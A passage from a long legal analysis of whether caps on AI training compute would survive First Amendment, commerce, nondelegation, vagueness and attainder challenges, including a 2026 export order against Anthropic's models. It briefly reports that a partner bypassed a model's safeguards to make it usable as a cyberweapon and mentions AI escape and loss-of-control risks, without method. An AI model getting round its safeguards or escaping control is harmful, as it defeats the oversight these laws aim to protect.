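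An administration that disliked how the largest developers' models discussed it could use a compute limit as leverage in the same way. But Minnesota's exemption did nothing to raise revenue, whereas the threshold in a cap identifies the runs that Congress considers dangerous, and *Minneapolis Star* allows different treatment when a special characteristic of the speaker justifies it. *Leathers* also supports the government, because the U.S. Supreme Court let Arkansas tax cable television differently from other media when the tax covered a broad range of goods and services and did not single out the press. The federal example cap likewise covers every kind of model.

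### How the Court chose the test in 2025

The closest recent precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had forbidden companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on 170 million American users. Everyone accepted that ByteDance could not sell in time, so the law amounted to a ban.

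The Court heard argument on January 10 and ruled for the government a week later. It said it had never set out a clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but heavily burden speakers, and it assumed that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought earlier cases left no doubt that it did.

The Court found the TikTok law content-neutral because the law applied based on foreign control, and the concern about data collection did not depend on what anyone posted. TikTok could not have avoided the ban by changing its videos. Similarly, a developer could not make an oversized training run lawful under the federal example cap by changing what it teaches the model to write.

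The law named one company, which would normally suggest that Congress was targeting a speaker. Relying on *Minneapolis Star*, the Court answered that TikTok's special characteristics, its enormous stock of personal data and its exposure to a foreign adversary, justified singling it out. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, but warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. A government lawyer defending a cap could therefore use the same method but would have to justify the cap separately.

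Five months later, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court used the same test to decide the dispute over Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children and may therefore demand proof of age. The Court considered the burden on adults, who have a right to see much of the material, incidental, like the burden on O'Brien. The majority rejected Texas's argument for rational basis review because intermediate scrutiny helps judges catch a legislature that uses a legitimate purpose to disguise censorship.

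The three dissenters objected that Texas had defined the restricted material by its content, an objection that would not apply to a limit on computation. The majority's reasoning would help developers more. It said earlier internet laws had faced strict scrutiny because they banned speech to adults outright, while Texas only required adults to identify themselves. The federal example cap is also an outright ban, but it bans a quantity of computation, whereas the earlier laws banned speech because of its sexual content.

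### The dispute over language models

Some lawyers think strict scrutiny should apply to a cap, at least for language models. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, separates a model's algorithms from its weights, as Mark and Scher do, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He sees algorithms as instructions, which courts usually review under *O'Brien*, and weights as data that represent a huge body of human speech. Developers choose that speech and decide how much each part should count, and the Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's words.

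Paradis compares two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC's. They would answer questions very differently, so he argues that each must contain something like a point of view. He does not think it matters that nobody can read weights directly, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. He concludes that a law limiting a language model's size deserves the same treatment as one regulating the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. He excludes models of protein folding and the game of Go from this argument. He also accepts that a law can sometimes survive strict scrutiny where national security is at stake.

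Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein had taken the other side in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defended SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The bill covered models trained with very large amounts of compute and models with equivalent capabilities. Developers would have had to certify that they had reasonably ruled out extreme hazards, such as helping someone build a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people, or else take precautions against them.

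The three authors see little human expression in a model's weights or outputs that such a law would restrict, for much the same reasons that Salib and Rozenshtein give in separate articles. If a court did find such expression, the authors expect it would apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold the bill.

Paradis argues persuasively that choosing training text can be expressive. His argument is weaker on the level of scrutiny, because a law can restrict pure speech and still be content-neutral. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control of the sound at concerts in Central Park, even though music is as protected as anything a developer makes. A limit on FLOP resembles a limit on volume more than a rule about tone, because it leaves the choice of text to the developer. A court could therefore accept everything Paradis says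 about weights and still apply intermediate scrutiny to the federal example cap.

### The interest and the evidence

Nobody is likely to deny that preventing mass deaths or a loss of human control is an important aim. The argument would be about whether the danger is real and whether training runs above 10^27 FLOP would create it.

In *TikTok*, the challengers argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of spying. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Congress may act on a prediction of harm if it draws a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, so the government did not have to show that China had already taken any data.

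How far that deference would extend to a cap depends on why the Court gave it. The national-security setting, to which an ABA Journal column on the decision attributes the deference, explains only part of it. The Court took the rule about predictions from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, a dispute over whether cable companies had to carry local television stations. It then gave the government's judgment additional respect because the case involved national security and foreign policy. Congress could claim the first kind of deference for any cap. The additional respect would be harder to get, because the TikTok law was about a foreign adversary and a cap would mostly restrain American companies. Congress would have a better claim to it if it showed that the danger included attacks on the country.

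*Turner* also shows the limits of deference. When the case first reached the Supreme Court, in 1994, the justices sent it back because the government had not produced enough evidence. They upheld the rule only in 1997, after the parties had added much more evidence to the record.

To justify a cap, Congress would need evidence in the record that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, that capabilities beyond some level create a serious danger, and that developers cannot reliably control that danger by other means. It would also need some reason for choosing 10^27, though a court would not expect it to prove that 9 × 10^26 is safe. Test results from companies and government evaluators would probably carry more weight than open letters or surveys of expert opinion.

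Some of the best evidence for a cap may be classified or commercially secret. In *TikTok* the government offered classified material that the challengers could not see, and the Court decided the case without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns. Congress should therefore put enough evidence in its public findings to support the cap without secret material.

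### Whether a compute limit fits its purpose

Challengers would argue that compute is a poor measure of danger. The cap would block a very large but harmless weather model, and as training methods improve, it would allow more of the runs it was meant to stop. If developers halved the compute needed to reach a given capability each year, a lawful run of 10^27 FLOP would after three years match what a run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP could achieve at the start of that period.

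A court applying intermediate scrutiny is unlikely to strike down a cap because it misses some dangerous training runs. In both *TikTok* and *Paxton*, the Court said that a government does not have to deal with every part of a problem at once. In *Paxton*, Texas could leave out search engines and most social media, even though children find pornography there. Better training methods do not defeat the cap either, because a court would compare the situation under the cap with the situation without one. Developers who could get eight times as much from each operation would get even further with unlimited compute.

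The harmless runs that the cap forbids are a bigger problem, because a law fails if a substantial part of its burden on speech does not advance its aim. It helps the government that this test counts only burdens on speech. A ban on large weather models may be wasteful, but it burdens very little speech. The relevant loss is whatever people could have expressed with a larger language model but cannot express with a lawful one. That loss may be small in the first year and considerable by 2029.

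Congress could try to improve the fit by exempting weather and protein models, but the cap would then fall mainly on language and image models, which is the singling out that *Minneapolis Star* warns against. A broad cap is easier to defend, even though it fits its purpose less closely.

The most obvious alternative to a cap is to let companies train what they like and require tests before release. The Court has repeatedly said that a content-neutral law does not fail just because a judge can think of a less restrictive one. TikTok's lawyers proposed disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, and opponents of Texas's law proposed filtering software on children's devices, but both lost. An important exception is *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which the Court struck down Massachusetts's buffer zones around abortion clinics, in part because the state had not seriously considered less restrictive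 measures that had worked elsewhere. Challengers to a cap would cite the EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York, which let developers train large models under supervision.

The government could answer that nobody has shown that those laws prevent the harm, and that a test before release comes too late if a model can do damage inside the company that built it. It could also dispute that testing restricts speech less than a cap would. Evaluators test a language model largely by reading what it writes, so a court might well find mandatory safety tests content-based, as Mark and Scher warn. Disclosure rules have a similar problem because they compel companies to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how courts have become less lenient toward such rules, and in xAI's challenge to a California law on training data, the trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny even to high-level summaries.

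A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that the federal example cap gives nobody a way to earn permission. ByteDance could have kept TikTok running by selling it, and SB 1047 would have let a developer proceed after showing that its model was reasonably safe. Even defenders of SB 1047 writing in Lawfare say it would have been badly tailored if California had rejected every safety certificate without reading it, and a flat cap comes close to doing that.

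The best reply is that Congress may use a flat rule when nobody can yet tell in advance which large runs are safe. The expiry date supports that reply, since it commits Congress to reconsidering the cap. Hearings would also support it if Congress examined testing and licensing and recorded why it thought them inadequate. Gorsuch was satisfied with the TikTok law partly because officials had spent years negotiating over alternatives before Congress acted. With a record like that, the federal example cap would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The result would be much less certain if Congress passed it after a few days of debate and without findings.

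### The same cap under strict scrutiny

Under strict scrutiny, the government would still have a compelling interest, but the features that make a flat cap easy to enforce would also make it harder to defend. Challengers could cite any harmless training run above 10^27 FLOP to argue for a narrower law.

Disputed science would also weaken the government's defense of a cap more under strict scrutiny. In *Paxton*, the Court contrasted two older cases about protecting children. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), it doubted that science had established that sexual material harms minors, yet upheld the law because minors had no right to the material. In *Brown*, the video-game case, it applied strict scrutiny and refused to defer to California's reading of competing psychological studies. A judge applying strict scrutiny to a cap would probably also refuse to defer to the legislature's position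 on questions that divide AI researchers.

The majority in *Paxton* said that strict scrutiny is fatal to a law except in "truly extraordinary circumstances". It counted only one law that the Court had upheld under strict scrutiny in a free-speech case, the ban on material support for terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. It did not count *Williams-Yulee*, a judicial-campaign case, because only four justices in the *Williams-Yulee* majority thought strict scrutiny applied.

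*Humanitarian Law Project* is at least a useful precedent for the government. Mark and Scher note that the Court did not require proof that either terrorist group was about to attack the United States, so preventing a future danger can be a compelling interest. The federal appeals court in Washington also assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the TikTok law and upheld it. But that law allowed TikTok to avoid the ban through a sale, and a flat cap offers no similar way out. The federal example cap would probably fail strict scrutiny unless the evidence was much stronger than Congress would need under the lower test.

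### A ban on persuasive models

If Congress replaced the FLOP limit with a ban on training any model that can change people's political views more effectively than a human campaigner, officials would have to study a model's arguments and their effect on an audience to decide whether the ban applied. Nobody could justify the ban without referring to what the model communicates, so a court that found that the ban burdened speech would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny.

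Congress would also struggle to show that effective persuasion is a harm the government may prevent. In *TikTok*, the government's second reason for its law was that China might secretly alter what Americans saw. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to endorse that reason and found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Gorsuch wrote more bluntly that one man's covert manipulation is another's "editorial discretion".

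That part of the decision matters for a compute cap passed with mixed motives. If the findings mentioned propaganda once and loss of control throughout, a court could conclude that Congress would have passed the cap even without the concern about propaganda. The TikTok law had unusually good evidence of this kind. The House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data, and the bill passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. A cap that passed narrowly after a debate about election interference would be harder to defend.

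Congress could ban models that break into computer networks without raising this First Amendment problem, because breaking into a network is conduct rather than speech. Instructions for making a pathogen are a closer case. Mark and Scher think such instructions are still speech, so strict scrutiny could apply, but they expect the government to have a reasonable chance of satisfying it because its interest is so strong and the forbidden content so specific.

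### A cap on language models only

A cap that applied the 10^27 limit only to language models would still be content-neutral on its face, because it would not depend on topic or viewpoint. But it would give developers their best chance to combine Paradis's argument with *Minneapolis Star*.

The government would need to point to a special characteristic, as it did with TikTok, to explain why the cap spared equally large training runs in chemistry or weather forecasting. It might say that general-purpose language models are the systems most likely to act independently across many tasks, and that a protein model cannot plan an escape. This justification is plausible, and with good evidence it could keep the case under intermediate scrutiny. The broader cap would not need this justification. If the concern is independent action, a drafter would do better to cover all models or define the target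 by that ability, even though it is harder to measure than a number of operations.

### A license before training

Replacing the flat limit with a license would answer the complaint that nobody can earn permission to train. Anyone who wanted to exceed 10^27 FLOP would apply to an agency and show that the run was safe. But the license would create a new difficulty, because requiring permission before speaking is a prior restraint.

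The strictest rules apply when the government orders someone not to publish. In 1971 it asked the courts to stop The New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. The standard of direct, immediate and irreparable harm comes from a justice's opinion in that case.

A federal judge found the test for a prior restraint satisfied in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to run an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The judge blocked publication, reasoning that a hydrogen bomb could destroy the right to life along with the right to speak. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

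*Progressive* gives a cap little support, though it appeals to people who compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons. It is a single trial court's decision and does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher add that the government in that case could point to what hydrogen bombs had already done, while a case about AI would rest on a prediction. They worry that a court might treat even a moratorium on AI development as a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects that activity. That seems unlikely for the federal example cap, because a prior restraint forbids a communication in advance and the cap does not forbid any communication.

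A licensing system is more exposed because an official decides each case. For licenses to speak, as Mark and Scher set out the rules, courts require:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a license;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court if the agency refuses;
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

These safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner challenged a board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. Without the safeguards, a censor could block a film by never reaching a decision. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in public parks, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system needs adequate standards and effective court review, but not all the *Freedman* safeguards.

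A training license could qualify for the more lenient review if the agency considered only matters such as data center security, the developer's ability to shut the run down, and the results of tests on smaller models for dangerous conduct. It would not qualify if the agency could refuse a license "in the public interest", because an official could then punish a company for its politics and give some other reason. A license that depended on the model's opinions would be even harder to defend. An American agency could not conduct the kind of review that Paradis describes in China, which examines a model's training data and answers to make sure that it expresses the right ideas.

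Even a neutral licensing system would need a deadline. Developers reserve chips and electricity months ahead, so an agency that delayed an application for a year could stop a training run without refusing the application. A statute could require a decision within a fixed period and let the developer go straight to court if the agency missed it. The statute should not treat silence as approval, because an overworked agency would then license runs it had no time to examine.

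## Objections to a federal cap that do not depend on speech

A developer that lost its free-speech case could still challenge the federal example cap by arguing that Congress has no power over training runs, that the law is too unclear to obey, or that it unfairly targets a few companies. If an agency set the limit, the developer could also argue that the decision belonged to Congress.

### Congress's power over commerce

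Unlike a state, which may forbid something simply because it is dangerous, Congress can act only under a power the Constitution gives it. For a training cap, the obvious one is the power to regulate commerce among the states.

The Supreme Court has read Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce broadly since the late 1930s. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, sowed 23 acres of wheat when his federal quota allowed 11.1. He objected that Congress could not regulate wheat he meant to use on his own farm. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court replied that a farmer who grows his own wheat buys less of it, and that many farmers doing the same would affect the national market.

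*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) extended that reasoning to two Californians who used marijuana on medical advice, as state law allowed. One grew her own and the other got hers free from growers. Six justices still upheld the federal ban. They asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that homegrown marijuana could end up in the interstate market it wanted to close, and they found that it did.

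A developer planning a run above 10^27 FLOP is much more involved in interstate trade than Filburn was. It buys huge amounts of chips and electricity and usually sells access to the finished model in every state. Even a company that kept the model for its own staff would resemble Filburn, since the model would do work that the company might otherwise have bought.

Challengers would rely on *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. The government had argued that guns in schools hurt the economy by causing violent crime, which raises insurance costs, and by worsening education, which produces less capable workers. Five justices answered that this reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything. Carrying a gun near a school is not an economic activity, and the statute required no connection to interstate trade.

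Congress should therefore defend a cap by pointing to the national market in models and computing power. It would be unwise to rely mainly on the argument that an AI catastrophe would damage the economy, because most catastrophes would. Congress can still be motivated by safety. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court upheld a ban on interstate shipment of goods made by underpaid workers and said that Congress's motives for regulating commerce were not a matter for judges.

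In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance, because Congress may regulate commerce but may not force people to take part in it. That limit does not help an AI developer, because a cap restricts what the developer does in a market it has already chosen to enter.

Congress may also have a more direct basis for a cap in its power over the internet. The Congressional Research Service noted in a report of September 3, 2026 that lower courts widely treat the internet as both a channel of interstate commerce (a route along which trade moves) and an instrumentality of it (a means of carrying trade). Congress can regulate either one directly. According to the news service Legis1, the report concludes that Congress could regulate how companies design, site, build and operate data centers because the centers perform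 vital functions in the network, though no court has ruled on the point. The argument is weaker for a cluster of chips that only trains models and serves no internet traffic, so a government lawyer would probably rely on *Raich* first.

The report also discusses taxes that discourage unwanted practices. The Supreme Court upheld the insurance requirement in *NFIB* as a tax, and Congress could similarly tax computation above 10^27 FLOP. But a company rich enough to pay could still train whatever it liked, and a court might see a tax high enough to stop everyone as a penalty.

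The anti-commandeering doctrine bars Congress from ordering state officials to enforce the cap, so Congress would need federal inspectors. It could still apply the cap to a state university's supercomputer, because the doctrine allows a federal rule that treats states and private companies alike. The objection to Congress's power would very probably fail.

### How much Congress may leave to an agency

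The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to someone else. In practice, a statute satisfies the doctrine if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for giving the executive branch too much discretion only twice, both times in 1935.

The challengers in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) sought a stricter rule. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or maximum, and the challengers argued that a power to raise money needs a numerical limit. Six justices disagreed because the statute told the commission whom to help and with what kinds of service, and required "sufficient" funding, which the Court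 read as both a minimum and a maximum. The Court also saw little sense in requiring a number, since Congress could comply by choosing an absurdly high one.

The federal example cap avoids the delegation problem because Congress chose the figure and the end date, but the figure will become outdated as training methods improve. Congress could let an agency lower the limit whenever it found that smaller runs could produce a model that its developer could not reliably shut down. That instruction would specify the danger and the finding the agency must make, which is probably enough under *Consumers' Research*. A bare power to set "bounds" on the growth of capabilities, the wording in the SAFE AI draft, would be riskier unless other provisions explained what the bounds were for.

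Mark and Scher worry more that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Drug law offers a partial answer. Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug without the usual procedure after finding that it posed an imminent hazard to public safety. People who then made or sold the drug could go to prison. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991). An AI agency with a similar power could impose a temporary limit while it worked on a permanent one.

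Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research* and would have enforced the nondelegation doctrine more strictly. A drafter who expects the Court to move toward their view should give the agency more detailed instructions than current law requires.

### Relying on an old statute

An administration that could not get a cap through Congress might try to impose one under an existing law. It would face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic and political importance.

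In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had read its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as letting it push the whole electricity industry from coal toward gas and renewables. The Supreme Court accepted that the words could be read that way but required much clearer authorization for so large a change.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency that arises largely abroad. The six justices disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, noting that no earlier president had used IEEPA for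 tariffs in its half century and that the government itself projected a $4 trillion effect on the deficit. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

The decision therefore produced no majority for extending the doctrine to emergencies or foreign affairs. *West Virginia* remains binding, however, and a nationwide limit on training by American companies is mainly a domestic matter. An agency that imposed such a limit under a general power over trade or industry would probably lose in court.

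IEEPA expressly lets the president "prohibit" transactions, which might make it seem a better basis for a training cap than for tariffs, but it covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A president might use it against a data center with a foreign owner, but it would not support a cap on a training run that an American company carried out with its own equipment and money. Mark and Scher likewise conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency power over AI development.

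### The export order against Anthropic

The administration nevertheless took two leading models off the market in June 2026 without a new statute. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before the company could give any foreign national access to either of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, and the company restored access the next day.

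*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the factual dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make it work as a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license for exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips, but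 this one applied to foreigners of every nationality.

The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. A user who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

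Commerce could answer that access lets a foreign rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign access would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters could not catch them.

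Even if the order was lawful, export law would be a poor basis for a training cap. A run that American staff carry out on American machines sends nothing abroad. Commerce could probably restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export controls, and losing those employees could badly slow a laboratory. But Commerce could not use that power to impose a 10^27 FLOP ceiling without facing the objection in *West Virginia*.

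Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order before Anthropic did, suing on June 23. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It claimed that the order exceeded the 2018 export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the suit, so a judge may never need to decide whether they were lawful.

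The episode still gave the government leverage. On June 2 the president had signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models. After the letter to Anthropic, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement licensing that is voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026) also describes it as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and noted in October that the administration had not published the framework. Companies will find it hard to challenge rules they cannot see, and those that want to keep selling their models may prefer to comply.

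### Whether the words give fair notice

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids Congress from punishing people under a law so vague that they have to guess what it prohibits. Courts require criminal laws to be clearer than laws that carry only civil penalties. A law can give fair notice even if it is harsh, unwise or far too broad.

A developer can easily tell whether a training run will exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since it can estimate the total in advance and count the operations as the run proceeds. Tech Policy Press objects that developers can improve a model cheaply without crossing a compute threshold. That objection concerns how well the limit works, but a developer can still know exactly where the limit is, even if it is in the wrong place.

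The statute should specify whether repeated operations count when a chip fails and the developer has to redo a week of training. It should also specify, as California's law does, whether operations on whole numbers count. A court would be unlikely to strike down the cap for leaving these details undefined, especially if the cap punished only developers who knew they were over the limit.

The Sanders–Casar bill is harder to defend, especially its ban on systems that match human performance across a broad range of domains. In their summary, Sanders and Casar do not say whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many domains count as a broad range. A developer who interprets these terms differently from a jury could face 20 years in prison.

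Reason points to further problems in the bill's list of "precursor" traits. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, but never defines it. It also forbids the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Reason notes that people could disagree about whether a doubling is enough to meet that standard.

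A defender of the bill could reply that criminal laws often depend on matters of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, even though a business might misjudge what a jury would find unreasonable. The recklessness requirement also helps, because in most criminal law a person is reckless only if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. Reason's complaint that the bill outlaws models already in use is about breadth rather than vagueness. If everyone agrees that today's models can automate research, their developers have had clear notice that the bill covers them.

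The reply works much better for the bill's ban on automating AI research than for the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence. A company whose model runs an entire research program without help could hardly claim to be surprised by the ban, but "could lead to" requires developers to predict a technology that does not exist. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court distinguished that law from those that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

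A court would probably try to save the bill by treating the six listed traits as the only ones it forbids. The Supreme Court did something similar in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), when it limited a vague fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks. The ban on matching human performance would remain vulnerable to a vagueness challenge unless Congress named the tests that determine whether a system matches it, or let developers get a binding ruling before training a system.

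### Laws aimed at a few companies

The Constitution forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. English parliaments used such bills to execute or banish their enemies. The Supreme Court has also applied the ban to modern penalties. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), it struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom a House committee considered subversive.

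TikTok made this argument against the law that forced its sale. The law was plainly specific because it named the company, but in December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim because it did not regard the law as punishment. The court reasoned that Congress was trying to prevent a future threat to national security and that ByteDance could sell the business. TikTok did not take this claim to the Supreme Court, which considered only free speech.

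The federal example cap is safer from a bill of attainder challenge than the TikTok law because it does not name anyone. It applies to any developer who can afford a large enough run, including companies that do not exist yet, and it does not penalize anyone for models trained before it took effect. A violator would get a trial before any penalty. A court could rule differently if Congress banned named companies from training because of what they had already done, particularly if legislators said the companies deserved it.

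The attainder clause restrains only legislatures, so it would not have helped Anthropic against the June letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which led some people to suspect retaliation. A company in that position could claim a denial of equal protection. It would have to show that officials deliberately treated it differently from similar companies without any rational reason, and a disputed security flaw might count as such a reason.

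### Interference with business

Early in the twentieth century, the Supreme Court often struck down economic laws for interfering with the freedom to make contracts. It abandoned that approach in 1937, and *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows how little remains of it. An Oklahoma law stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye specialist, but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. The Court admitted that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but upheld it because the legislature might have thought that prescriptions were needed often enough to justify a general rule. The Court also allowed the exemption, since a legislature need not solve a whole problem at once.

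A training cap would pass rational basis review even if most experts thought 10^27 was the wrong limit. Congress could rationally believe that a temporary cap would give researchers time to improve methods for controlling AI, and under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) it would need no evidence for that belief.

Newer companies might object more specifically that the cap favors companies that have already trained a model above the limit. Those companies could keep selling that model until the end of 2029, while their rivals could not build an equivalent. *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976) makes that argument difficult to win. New Orleans banned food carts from its French Quarter but exempted vendors who had worked there for at least eight years, and only two qualified. The Court upheld the exemption because the city could choose to phase the carts out gradually.

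Some lower courts have refused to accept that protecting established businesses is a legitimate purpose in itself. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for Benedictine monks who made caskets, striking down a Louisiana rule that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell them. Start-ups could cite that case if the largest developers had lobbied for a cap, but the government would need only one plausible safety reason to defend it.

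Due process also entitles people to a hearing before the government takes away certain benefits, but a general law such as a flat cap does not require a hearing for each company it affects. A developer that had already been granted a training license would be entitled to one, because it would have an established right to lose. Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of licensing negligible overall, but they advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The statute should also specify how quickly a developer can get a hearing if the agency suspends its license during a training run, because thousands of reserved chips may sit idle in the meantime.

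## State caps and the dormant Commerce Clause

A state cap faces an objection that a federal cap does not, because one state's law can disrupt trade across the country. The Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

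A challenger could argue that the example state cap discriminates against other states, that it controls what people do outside the state, or that it burdens interstate trade far more than it helps residents. The answer to each argument depends on whether the state enacts version (a), which bans training above the limit inside the state, or version (b), which bans offering in the state any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place.

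### Discrimination against other states

A state discriminates when it shields local businesses from outside competitors. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), New York had closed its market to milk from other states unless the farmers received New York's minimum price, so farmers who could produce milk more cheaply elsewhere lost their advantage. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, as it nearly always does with such laws. In a rare exception, *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the Court let Maine ban imported baitfish because they might carry parasites and nobody had a reliable way to inspect them.

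Version (a) does not protect anyone in the state. It burdens local data centers and the companies that use them, while rivals in other states can keep training.

Version (b) applies the same limit to local and outside developers, but in a state with no large AI companies it would affect only outsiders. That alone does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, even though no oil producers were based in Maryland and the whole burden fell on companies from other states. The Court upheld the law because it favored one way of doing business over another, not local companies over outsiders.

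A drafter could still turn version (b) into a discriminatory law by accident. Suppose the state exempted large models trained at sites where its own inspectors could watch. A developer would have to move its training into the state to qualify, and the state would gain the jobs and investment, even though the exemption would look like a sensible safety measure. An exemption for large models already on sale would also raise suspicion of discrimination if the only such model belonged to a local company.

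Challengers would also look at who lobbied for the law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) warns that large companies may support state AI rules that keep out smaller competitors from elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. Even they consider discrimination a minor issue, because few state AI bills openly favor local developers.

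### The pork case

The most important recent decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down, stand up or turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the initial cost would fall on farms in other states. Two farm groups sued, estimating that the rule would raise production costs by 9.2 percent, or about $13 a pig, and require farmers to invest between $290 million and $348 million.

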